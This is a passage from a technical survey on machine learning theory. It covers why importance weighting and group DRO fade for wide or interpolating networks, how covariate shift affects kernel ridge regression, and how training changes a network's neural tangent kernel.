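so each example in effect has its own ridge, $\lambda/q_i$. Suppose two inputs have similarity 0.8 and labels 1 and 0. With $\lambda=0.1$ and equal weights, the fit predicts 0.81 and 0.14 at these inputs. With ten times the weight on the second, it predicts 0.79 and 0.02. At $\lambda=0.001$, every prediction is within 0.003 of its label under either set of weights.

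The identity above also holds for the ridge solution, which allows us to bound how far a ridge fit can be from the exact fit:

$$\big|\hat f(x)-k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{K(x,x)}{s_{\min}}}\;\big\|\hat f(X)-\mathbf y\big\|,$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf K$. Weights can matter only as far as the model leaves training error for them to redistribute. If two training inputs are nearly identical, though, $s_{\min}$ is tiny, and even a small training error leaves room for a large effect.

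### The theorem for wide networks

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended this argument to wide networks and to weights that change during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses changing weights to train a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set instead of for one test distribution. In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of known groups. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of that group's current loss, so badly fitted groups gain weight.

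Zhai and colleagues' theorem concerns a fully connected network of width $m$, trained on squared loss with a small enough learning rate and with example weights that each tend to a positive limit. With high probability over the initialization, the network's output after unlimited training differs by at most order $m^{-1/4}$ from that of the same network trained without weights, at every test input of norm at most one. They note that the $1/4$ can be brought arbitrarily close to $1/2$.

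The theorem requires an activation function with a Lipschitz derivative, which excludes ReLU. It also requires the output-layer weights to start at zero. Zhai and colleagues added this condition after finding errors in the linearization proof by Lee, Xiao and colleagues. The theorem covers importance weighting with positive weights, and group DRO if its group weights converge. A version of DRO that keeps giving zero weight to well-fitted examples may not satisfy the condition on the limits of the weights.

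Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result with six MNIST images, five 0s and one 1, and a linear model with 784 weights. Unweighted training, importance weighting and group DRO all reduced the training loss to zero and reached the same weight vector. With a penalty of 0.1 on the squared weights, the three solutions were still nearly identical. With a penalty of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the solutions differed. Because the model is linear, the experiment checks the algebra but does not test whether a network stays close to its linearization.

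They proved a similar bound for wide networks trained with a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters. If the final training loss is below $\epsilon$, the weighted and penalized network differs from the unweighted, unpenalized one by at most order $m^{-1/4}+\sqrt\epsilon$. The example weights therefore can't have much influence unless the penalty is strong enough to raise the training loss noticeably.

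### When regularized regression needs weights

Statistical theory usually assumes noisy labels and a ridge penalty chosen to average out the noise. The training error of such a fit stays near the noise variance however large the dataset, so reweighting the data can change the fit. Whether reweighting improves the fit depends on the shift and the target.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied targets with a finite kernel norm (the functions with a finite norm form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). If the density ratio never exceeds $B$, they proved that unweighted kernel ridge regression is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This means that no method has a substantially faster rate on the worst problem in the class. When the kernel's eigenvalues under the test distribution fall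 like $j^{-2a}$, the squared error is of order

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2 B\log n}{n}\right)^{2a/(2a+1)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The shift costs as much as dividing the sample size by $B$. Unweighted regression can achieve this because a bounded ratio guarantees that every function has at least $1/B$ of its test mean square under the training distribution, so the training data contain some information about every direction that matters.

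The ridge must shrink in proportion to $B^{-1/(2a+1)}$ as the shift grows. For $a=1$, raising $B$ eightfold halves the best ridge and quadruples the error bound. The method requires only $B$, the upper limit on the ratio, not the ratio at each input. If $B$ is unknown, one can use unlabeled test inputs to choose the ridge. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* describes a method by Kaizheng Wang (2026) that assigns provisional labels to these inputs and achieves nearly minimax rates.

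The form of regularization matters too. Without a shift, minimizing the training error among functions whose norm is no larger than the target's works as well as ridge regression. Ma and colleagues constructed shifts under which the worst-case error of this constrained fit is at least of order $B^3/n^2$. If $B$ grows like $n^{2/3}$, that error does not shrink as $n$ grows, while the error of ridge regression falls roughly like $n^{-2/9}$. Under these shifts, a function that fits well must have a norm well above the target's, so the constraint excludes it.

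Minimax optimality concerns worst-case rates, so weights may still reduce the error for a particular target and shift. They help most when the model cannot represent the target. For example, if we fit a straight line to $x^2$ with unlimited data, training inputs uniform on $[0,1]$ and test inputs uniform on $[0.5,1]$, unweighted least squares gives the line $x-0.17$. Weighting by the density ratio gives $1.5x-0.54$, whose test error is sixteen times smaller. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) explains that, more generally, unweighted kernel ridge regression need not converge to the best approximation of the target under the test distribution.

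Misspecification is milder when the target is too rough to have a finite kernel norm but functions with a finite norm can approximate it arbitrarily well. If the ratio is bounded by $B$, unweighted regression can still converge, since the shifted error is at most $B$ times the matched error. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* gives rates for weighted methods in this setting, such as weighted ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent. With a bounded ratio, these methods achieve the minimax rate for targets outside the RKHS that are not too rough. For rougher targets the guaranteed rate is slower, and whether the gap can be closed is an open problem. These results don't show that unweighted regression does worse.

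### Unbounded and unknown density ratios

A density ratio can be unbounded even when the shift is small. If the training inputs are Gaussian with variance 0.9 and the test inputs have variance 1, the ratio grows without limit in the tails. Ma and colleagues also considered shifts where the ratio may be unbounded but its average square under the training distribution, $V^2$, is finite. They weighted each example by its density ratio, capped at $\sqrt{nV^2}$. For kernels with uniformly bounded modes, this truncated weighting is nearly minimax optimal, with $V^2$ replacing $B$ apart from logarithmic factors. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* avoids the condition on the modes, which is hard to verify, but makes stronger assumptions about the moments of the ratio. Its truncated weights achieve nearly optimal rates for targets inside the RKHS. For rougher targets, it proves convergence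 at a rate that may not be optimal.

In the Gaussian example, $V^2$ is about 1.006, so the shift barely weakens a bound of this type. But $V^2$ multiplies across independent coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, each shifted by the same small amount, it is about 500, and the bound is no better than it would be for a sample 500 times smaller without a shift. Mild shifts can make importance weighting very noisy when inputs have many dimensions.

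In practice the ratio is also unknown. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from unlabeled training and test inputs. The method first uses a kernel estimator for the relative ratio, which is the test density divided by a mixture of both densities. For an equal mixture this is $2w/(1+w)$, which never exceeds 2. The method then truncates the estimate and converts it back to the ordinary ratio. Truncation is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors at the top of the range. For example, ordinary ratios of 100 and 1,000 correspond to relative ratios of 1.980 and 1.998. Weighted regression with these estimates achieves nearly optimal rates if there are enough unlabeled inputs. The number required grows as a power of the number of labeled examples, and a higher power extends the guarantee to a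 wider range of targets.

### Fading weights in classifiers

Most experiments on reweighting use cross-entropy, which the squared-loss theorem does not cover. Weights can still fade, for a different reason. Let $z$ be an example's margin, which is the model's output multiplied by the label $\pm1$. For large margins the two-class loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\log w)}.$$

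Weighting an example by 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing its margin by 5.5. If training can separate the classes, the margins grow without limit and this fixed offset becomes negligible. A linear classifier then converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. That boundary depends on the positions of the points but not on their weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) reported experiments in which the effect of the weights faded during training, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed this explanation.

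Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% agreement between runs that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the weights mattered no more than the seed.

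The effect of importance weights can fade slowly. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase-detection task, heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Importance weighting may therefore work in ordinary use because training stops early. Removing examples from one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect on the predictions. This fits the kernel formula, in which giving an example a small positive weight leaves the final fit unchanged, but deleting it changes $\mathbf K$ and $\mathbf y$.

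Byrd and Lipton describe their setting as label shift. But an image of a cat or dog almost always determines its label, so changing the class proportions leaves $q(y\mid x)$ nearly unchanged, and the experiment is also informative about covariate shift. The best possible classifier is then the same for all weights, so the weights might have little effect for that reason alone. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels, and the weights still had little effect once the network could fit the flipped labels.

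A penalty on the network's squared weights restored some of the effect of reweighting the data, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The penalty keeps the margins from growing without limit by discouraging large weights, which dropout does not penalize. In residual networks, the effect of reweighting lasted through 1,000 epochs with batch normalization and largely disappeared without it. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain this difference.

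Zhai and colleagues extended the result for linear classifiers to example weights that change during training. They could not extend it to wide networks trained without a penalty, because these networks diverge from their linearizations, as in Yu and colleagues' theorem. With a penalty and a final training loss below $\epsilon$, the network makes the same classifications as the maximum-margin version of its linearization, except in a region near that classifier's boundary. The region's width is proportional to $(-\log 2\epsilon)^{-1/2}$, so cutting the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows it by only about a third.

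### Strong regularization and early stopping

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on tasks where a spurious correlation, such as that between a bird's type and its background, misleads models on rare groups. The experiments fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water), CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The smallest training group had 56, 1,387 and 1,521 examples respectively. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

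| | Standard training | Standard, group DRO | Strong penalty | Strong penalty, group DRO | Early stopping | Early stopping, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | – | – | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, all the models fitted the training data almost perfectly, and group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. With a penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual size, or with early stopping, the models still made training errors, which the group weights could redistribute, and group DRO then did far better. Its average accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. Strong penalties did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

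Regularization alone did not prevent poor accuracy on the rare groups. On the two image tasks it lowered their accuracy, because an unweighted model that can't fit every example makes its errors on those that contribute least to the average loss. Even with weights, a model that is accurate on a tiny group in training may be less accurate on new examples from that group. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds model, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore gave smaller groups even higher priority in training.

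Waterbirds under standard training is an exception to the pattern. Both models reached 100% training accuracy, yet group DRO was 17 points better on the worst group. Interpolation needs to be distinguished from the kernel regime here. Whatever its architecture, a model with zero training loss also has zero loss under every weighting of the examples, so the weighted loss cannot distinguish between such models. But having zero loss does not determine which of these models training will find.

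In the kernel regime, training from a given start can reach only one exact fit, so the example weights cannot affect the outcome. A network that learns features may reach different fits depending on the path training takes, and the example weights affect that path. The Waterbirds result is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because the standard settings included a small penalty and batch normalization, and training ran for a finite time.

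Early stopping also doesn't reliably help outside such benchmarks. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on more realistic shifts in which reweighting methods mostly did no better than unweighted training, even with early stopping.

### Losses that keep the weights' effect

If fading comes from the exponential tail of the loss, a different tail should prevent it. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) replaces the exponential tail with one that falls like $z^{-\alpha}$, where $z$ is the margin. A weight $w$ then gives $w z^{-\alpha} = (z/w^{1/\alpha})^{-\alpha}$, which divides the margin by a constant instead of subtracting a constant from it. This effect is proportional to the margin, so it persists as the margins grow. For linear classifiers on separable data, the paper proves that gradient descent converges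 to a direction that depends on the importance weights.

The usual importance weights are not the best ones for this loss. Suppose one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, but both are equally common in testing. For a loss that falls like $1/z$, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues' guarantee uses a weight of about $\tau^3$ for the rare class instead of $\tau$. This is because examples in very high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and each one's contribution to the classifier grows only as the cube root of its weight. If the rare class has a tenth as many examples, each must contribute ten times as much, which takes a weight of 1,000. In this setting, the weighted classifier's test error tends to zero if the class means are far enough apart, while the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

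They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, with a 10:1 class imbalance, and on 2% of CelebA, continuing after training accuracy reached 100%. Reweighting had little effect with cross-entropy. With the new loss, reweighting improved accuracy on both datasets, by up to 9 percentage points over reweighted cross-entropy. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 improved accuracy further. After extensive tuning, a competing loss that rescales the outputs of each class did 2 points better on the cats and dogs, so the new loss is not clearly the best remedy. But the results show that weights can still affect a classifier that fits all the training labels.

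For squared loss in the kernel regime, reweighting doesn't change the exact fit, because training can reach only one function that matches every label's value. In classification, many functions put every example on the correct side of the decision boundary, so the weights can affect which one training finds.

### Neural regression with estimated weights

Recent statistical work on networks under covariate shift avoids interpolation altogether. It studies the network that minimizes a weighted training loss among networks of limited size, too small to fit the noise. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* combines several training sources this way. If source $j$ has $n_j$ examples, noise variance $\sigma_j^2$ and a parameter $\delta_j$ that measures its shift, the sources together are worth

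$$n_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j\frac{n_j}{(1+\delta_j)\,\sigma_j^2}$$

examples. With equal noise, 10,000 examples from a source with $\delta_j=4$ count as much as 2,000 from the test distribution. The method truncates the density ratios and gives noisier sources less weight.

The error falls like $n_{\text{eff}}^{-2s/(2s+D)}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Here $s$ measures the smoothness of the target. The target is a composition of simpler functions, and $D$ is the largest number of variables that any one of them combines. For example, a target of 100 variables might be composed of functions of two variables each. With $s=2$, halving the error then takes about 2.8 times as much data, compared with about 67 million times as much for a general function of 100 variables with the same smoothness. Standard kernel methods generally cannot exploit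 this structure, so this advantage lies outside the kernel regime. The theorem assumes that training finds the best network in the class, and nobody has shown that gradient descent does so.

The same paper gives a version for unknown ratios, which adds a term for the error in estimating them and chooses the truncation level on held-out data. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (Kengne and Mossa Ockegna, 2026) estimates the ratio with one network and uses it to weight the training of a second, achieving nearly minimax rates even for several kinds of time series. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Xing and Xu, 2026) proves minimax rates for data with several measurements per subject, for both bounded and unbounded ratios. Other work looks for conditions under which unweighted neural regression is accurate enough,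 or adds unlabeled test inputs to the training objective.

Learned features may also make weighting less noisy. Ordinary density ratios include shifts in inputs that are irrelevant to the label, which don't need correcting. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses the trade-off between the bias from ignoring a relevant shift and the added error from weighting for an irrelevant one. Its method first learns a representation that keeps what predicts the label, then weights examples by the shift that remains in that representation. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates, if the label depends on only ten of them, weighting by those ten lowers $V^2$ from about 500 to 1.06.

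## How training changes a network's kernel

The predictions about harmful shifts, width, extrapolation and reweighting all assume that the kernel stays fixed throughout training. We can check this assumption directly because the empirical NTK depends only on the current weights. In networks of ordinary size trained in ordinary ways, the kernel usually changes a lot and becomes more closely related to the labels.

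### Measuring the change

A comparison of two kernels should ignore their overall size, since multiplying a kernel by a constant leaves the ridgeless prediction $k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y$ unchanged. Centred kernel alignment has this property. Take two kernel matrices on the same inputs, subtract the row and column means from each, and call the results $\tilde K$ and $\tilde K'$. Their alignment is

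$$\frac{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}'^{\,2}}}.$$

Centred kernel alignment equals 1 if the two centred matrices are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. Some researchers instead use the ordinary correlation between the matrices' entries, which behaves similarly.

Neither measure shows whether a change was useful. To test this, one can run kernel regression with the after-kernel, which is the empirical NTK at the end of training, and compare its test error with that of the initial kernel.

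### Measurements from 2020 to 2022

*Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2020) compares a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with an infinitely wide network of the same architecture. The kernel it compares is the product of a unit's activations at two inputs, averaged over the units in a layer. This is the deep version of the random-feature kernel, not the NTK. Before training, the finite and infinite kernels were highly correlated in every layer. After training, the correlation was about 0.5 at the first layer and fell to almost zero in later layers.

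During training, the kernel moved towards the label kernel, which is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with the label kernel rose from layer to layer, and the last layer's kernel had a few large eigenvalues of similar size, as the label kernel does. The architecture alone therefore gives almost no information about which images the trained network treats as similar in its last layers.

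Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, studied which training choices cause networks to leave the kernel regime. They first trained networks on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, a small learning rate and no weight decay, which should keep them close to that regime, and then changed one choice at a time. Weight decay and learning rates above the threshold each moved even wide networks out of the kernel regime. These departures mostly improved accuracy. Weight decay added one or two percentage points in every architecture they tried, and a large learning rate added up to five in one convolutional network.

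Averaging the outputs of several networks, or subtracting each network's initial output, reduces the random scatter between training runs, which an infinitely wide network's average prediction does not have. Fully connected networks were less accurate than their kernels, but averaging their outputs closed the gap, so scatter explains most of it. However, ensembles of convolutional networks that average over image positions before the output layer clearly outperformed the best kernels. Scatter cannot explain this advantage. Feature learning is the obvious candidate, but accuracy is only indirect evidence of it, since two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

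Comparing models at one dataset size can also mislead, because the model that does better with 1,000 examples may do worse with 100,000. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast the error falls with more data. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 and fitted a curve proportional to $n^{-\beta}$ to its test error, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

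| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The set-up favoured the kernel regime, because the networks used the NTK scaling and learning rates low enough for the kernel models to converge. All three rows would therefore agree at infinite width. Networks a quarter as wide and sixteen times as wide still had exponents of about 0.28. When Vyas and colleagues fixed the training set at 4,000 images and widened the network, its error first fell, then rose towards the NTK's error as the network approached the kernel regime. Most networks used in practice have many more training examples than units per layer, so they are far from the theorems' limit.

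The after-kernel accounts for the network's advantage. When Vyas and colleagues trained a network on $n$ images and then used its after-kernel for regression on the same images, the test error was close to the network's own. But no single after-kernel matches the network this closely at every dataset size. When the kernel learned from 16,000 images was held fixed and fitted to varying amounts of data, its test error scaled with an exponent of only 0.103. The after-kernel also kept improving as the network was trained on more images, up to about a million.

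Vyas and colleagues plotted the test error of extracted kernels on logarithmic axes. The kernel was almost constant for the first half epoch, then improved at a steady rate until the network had fitted nearly all its training labels. This contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that the kernel changes quickly for a few epochs and then settles down. If it did, a kernel taken early in training might have been a good enough approximation.

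### Recent measurements of width

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, measured how quickly the change in the kernel shrinks as width grows. They trained fully connected networks with three and four layers on small samples of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and recorded the relative change in the trace of the NTK (the sum of the kernel matrix's diagonal entries). This change fell roughly as the width to the power $-0.8$ with three layers and $-0.7$ with four, so making a network ten times wider reduces the change to about 16–20% of its previous size.

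Nikolaou and colleagues also tracked the effective rank, a measure of how many eigenvalues matter. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ are the normalized eigenvalues, so ten equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 10. The effective rank after training grew with width in narrow networks, then levelled off in wider ones. In most experiments, it levelled off at about the width where the change in the trace began to shrink. They interpret this width as the largest that supports feature-driven scaling, and put it at about 500 for the two simpler datasets and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

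Large language models may not be close to the kernel regime, even though their feed-forward layers are more than ten times as wide. Nikolaou and colleagues warn that the widths they report do not transfer directly to other architectures. Their experiments also kept the training set small as the width grew, whereas language models train on far more examples than they have units in a layer, and may use a scaling such as μP.

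Neither the trace nor the effective rank would change if the modes rotated towards the labels while the eigenvalues stayed the same. The shifted error depends on the modes, so a nearly constant trace is not enough to justify using the initial kernel.

### One large gradient step

A one-hidden-layer network shows how labels get into a kernel. Let the inputs be Gaussian with $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1, and let the target depend on a single direction, so that $y = g(u\cdot x)$ plus noise for some unit vector $u$. The hidden weights $w_j$ start as independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $I/d$. Holding the output weights $a_j$ fixed, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on $n$ examples changes each hidden unit's weights by

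$$\Delta w_j = \frac{\eta\,a_j}{n\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

With small output weights, $f$ starts near zero. In high dimensions one can also replace $\sigma'$ by its average, because what remains is spread thinly over many directions. Every unit then moves along the same vector,

$$\hat\beta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i ,$$

by an amount proportional to its own $a_j$.

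For Gaussian inputs the average of $y\,x$ is $\mu u$, where $\mu$ is the average slope of $g$. The units therefore move along the target direction, plus a random error from the finite sample whose squared length is about $(d/n)$ times the average of $y^2$. The squared cosine of the angle between $\hat\beta$ and $u$ is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + (d/n)\,\mathbb E[y^2]} ,$$

in agreement with the formula that Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, derived. For a noiseless linear target, the cosine is 0.71 with one example per dimension and 0.95 with nine. If the average slope of $g$ is zero, as it is for $g(z)=z^2-1$, the step finds nothing.

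After the step, the hidden weights vary more along $\hat\beta$ than in any other direction. Random matrix theory calls this extra variance a spike. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, proved that the resulting kernel is close to that of Gaussian hidden weights with covariance $G/d$, where

$$G = A\,I + B\,uu^\top .$$

The spike strength $B$ is of order $\eta^2/d$, so a step size $\eta$ of order $\sqrt d$ gives a spike of order one. $A$ is close to 1 unless the step is extremely large.

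### The same kernel on stretched inputs

A Gaussian vector $w$ with covariance $G/d$ has the same distribution as $G^{1/2}z$, where $z$ has covariance $I/d$. Since $G^{1/2}$ is symmetric,

$$w\cdot x = (G^{1/2}z)\cdot x = z\cdot(G^{1/2}x).$$

The learned features at $x$ are therefore ordinary random features at $G^{1/2}x$. If $K_0$ is the kernel before the step and $K_1$ the kernel after it,

$$K_1(x,x') = K_0\big(G^{1/2}x,\;G^{1/2}x'\big).$$

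Regression with the learned kernel is the same as regression with the initial kernel on inputs stretched by $G^{1/2}$. If the test inputs have covariance $C$, the stretched test inputs have covariance $G^{1/2}CG^{1/2}$. With $A=1$ and $B=8$, the matrix $G$ has eigenvalue 9 along $u$ and 1 in every other direction, so $G^{1/2}$ triples lengths along $u$ and does not change lengths in the other directions. Along $u$, a test variance of 0.5 becomes 4.5 and the training variance goes from 1 to 9. The ratio of test to training variance along $u$ is still one half, but the training data now has far more variance along $u$ than in any other direction.

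For ReLU units, $u\cdot x$ is a kernel mode with eigenvalue $1/(4d)$ before the step, as is every other linear function of the same size. Lobo and colleagues showed that, with $A=1$, the step raises the eigenvalue of $u\cdot x$ to $(1+B)/(4d)$ and leaves those of the perpendicular linear functions unchanged. A spike of $B=8$ multiplies the eigenvalue by nine, so at the same effective ridge, a mode that was half learned becomes 90% learned.

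The modes also change, which changes the overlap matrix. The top mode of the initial kernel depends only on the length of $x$, but after the step the top mode includes a term in $(u\cdot x)^2$.

This analysis covers only the hidden layer's kernel, the random-feature part of the NTK, and assumes that the output layer is fitted afterwards. Lobo and colleagues compared it with a ReLU network of width 400 on 300-dimensional inputs. As the training data grew, the network's error approached that of the spiked kernel, which was given $u$ in advance.

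### Larger steps and a second step

When the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension, a random-feature model can learn only linear functions. Cui and colleagues showed that one gradient step with $\eta$ proportional to $d$ partly removes this limit. The model can then learn nonlinear functions of the input's component along the spike, but still only linear functions of the perpendicular components. In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and a tanh target, a network without the step learned a straight line along $u$. After a step on 2.5 examples per dimension, it closely reproduced the curve. Their formula for the test error, which relies on the replica method, matched the simulations well.

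One step can still find only one direction. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, worked out what a second step adds when the width, dimension and sample size grow in proportion. If the two step sizes grow with the width as $m^{\alpha_1}$ and $m^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents below one half, the number of additional directions is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{\tfrac12-\alpha_1}\right\rfloor ,$$

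up to a limit set by the activation function. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.4 give two more directions. If the exponents add up to less than one half, the second step adds none, and on the same data the two steps are equivalent to a single longer one.

Whether the new directions are useful depends on whether the second step reuses the first step's data. For the target $g(z)=z^3-3z$, whose average slope is zero, the first step does not find $u$. A second step on fresh examples does not find it either, whatever the step sizes, but a second step on the same examples can, because the first step has partly memorized them. The linear estimate $\hat\beta\cdot x_i$ at a training input contains a multiple of that input's own label, so the second gradient includes higher powers of the label, and $y^3$ is correlated with $u\cdot x$ although $y$ is not. In simulations by Moniri and Hassani with 40,000 examples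 in 14,000 dimensions, the learned weights aligned with the target direction only when both steps used the same data.

### Using a learned kernel in the error formula

Reusing data helps the network here, but it also makes a learned kernel hard to use in Canatar and colleagues' formula, which needs a kernel that does not depend on the training set. Ordinary training uses the same examples throughout, but Lobo and colleagues and Cui and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting the output layer to fresh examples. The kernel is then fixed given the data from the first step, so one can compute its modes and overlap matrix as before.

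The difference can be large. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks without nonlinear units, scaled so that features evolve at infinite width. They proved that one gradient step changes the kernel of layer $\ell$ to

$$K_1(x,x') = K(x,x') + s\,h(x)\,h(x'), \qquad h(x)=k(x)^\top\mathbf y, \qquad s = \frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\cdot\frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6}.$$

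The new term contains the training labels, and it is much stronger in deeper layers: the last fraction is 1 in the first layer and 385 in the tenth. Now fit the same examples again with this kernel and no ridge. Its matrix on the training inputs is $\mathbf K_1 = \mathbf K(I+s\,\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top\mathbf K)$, and its similarities to a new input are $k_1(x)^\top = k(x)^\top(I+s\,\mathbf y\mathbf y^\top\mathbf K)$. The factor in brackets cancels, so

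$$k_1(x)^\top\mathbf K_1^{-1}\mathbf y = k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y .$$

Without a ridge, the prediction stays the same even though the kernel has changed, possibly by a lot. With a ridge, the new prediction is the old one multiplied by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of the ridge's shrinkage.

Suppose there are 50 noiseless examples of a linear target in 100 independent dimensions of equal variance. Ridgeless regression with the initial kernel leaves an error of 50% of the target's variance. Suppose the step then adds a spike of 8 along $\hat\beta$, for which $\rho^2$ is one third. If we treat the new kernel as fixed, the formula predicts an error of 35%. This is correct when the new kernel is used to fit 50 fresh examples, although fitting all 100 examples together would determine the target exactly. When the new kernel is used to fit the original 50, the error is still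 50%.

This is an extreme case, and trained networks can behave quite differently. Vyas and colleagues also fitted their after-kernels to fresh images and got an error close to that on the reused images. A learned kernel may therefore work in the formula for some networks, but this needs checking for each network.

### More change does not mean better features

Bhandarkar and Hanin's result also shows that features can move towards the target without improving predictions. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step size and ridge does better than the initial kernel with its best ridge. Training can beat that kernel only if the inputs vary more along some direction related to the target. When there is one example for every five dimensions and the inputs vary far more along such a direction, the result guarantees an advantage once the squared alignment between that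 direction and the target exceeds about 6% of the noise variance.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, made a broader version of this point experimentally. They measured the strength of feature learning as 1 minus the alignment between the empirical NTK before and after training, and compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones. A network can't learn anything general from shuffled labels, so a measure of useful features should distinguish the two groups, but this measure failed to do so for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

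On staircase functions, such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, the kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference and barely affected the test error. Shuffled labels are a harsh test, and kernel change might still predict accuracy among networks that all train on true labels. However, the results show that a large kernel change is not evidence of good features.

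Göring and colleagues propose measuring a network's benefit over its NTK as the NTK's test error minus the network's. On staircase functions, the network's error was orders of magnitude smaller beyond about 1,000 examples, while on CIFAR-10 the two errors were similar up to about 10,000. This gap is easy to interpret, but one can't use it to predict test error because computing it requires the test error. It also depends on the test distribution, so a network could have lower error than its kernel on inputs that match the training distribution but higher error on shifted ones.

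Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, study the representation instead of the kernel. Each class of images forms a cloud of points in the network's last layer. They project the clouds onto a random subspace, split the classes into two groups at random, and find how many dimensions the subspace needs before a flat boundary can separate the groups. The manifold capacity is the number of classes divided by this number of dimensions. It is approximately $(1+R^{-2})/D$, where $R$ is the clouds' radius relative to the distance of their centres from the origin and $D$ is their effective dimension. With $D = 10$, halving $R$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the capacity from 0.2 to 0.5.

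Chou and colleagues varied the output scale of image networks to move them between the kernel regime and feature learning. The increase in capacity during training followed the scale more reliably than measures based on weights or the NTK did. The formula also distinguishes feature learning that shrinks the clouds from feature learning that flattens them, which a single number would merge. Because capacity uses the class labels, it comes closer than kernel alignment to measuring useful change. But its value depends on the images used to compute it, and clouds that are compact and well separated for matched images may spread out and overlap for shifted ones.

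## When learned features reduce the harm from a shift

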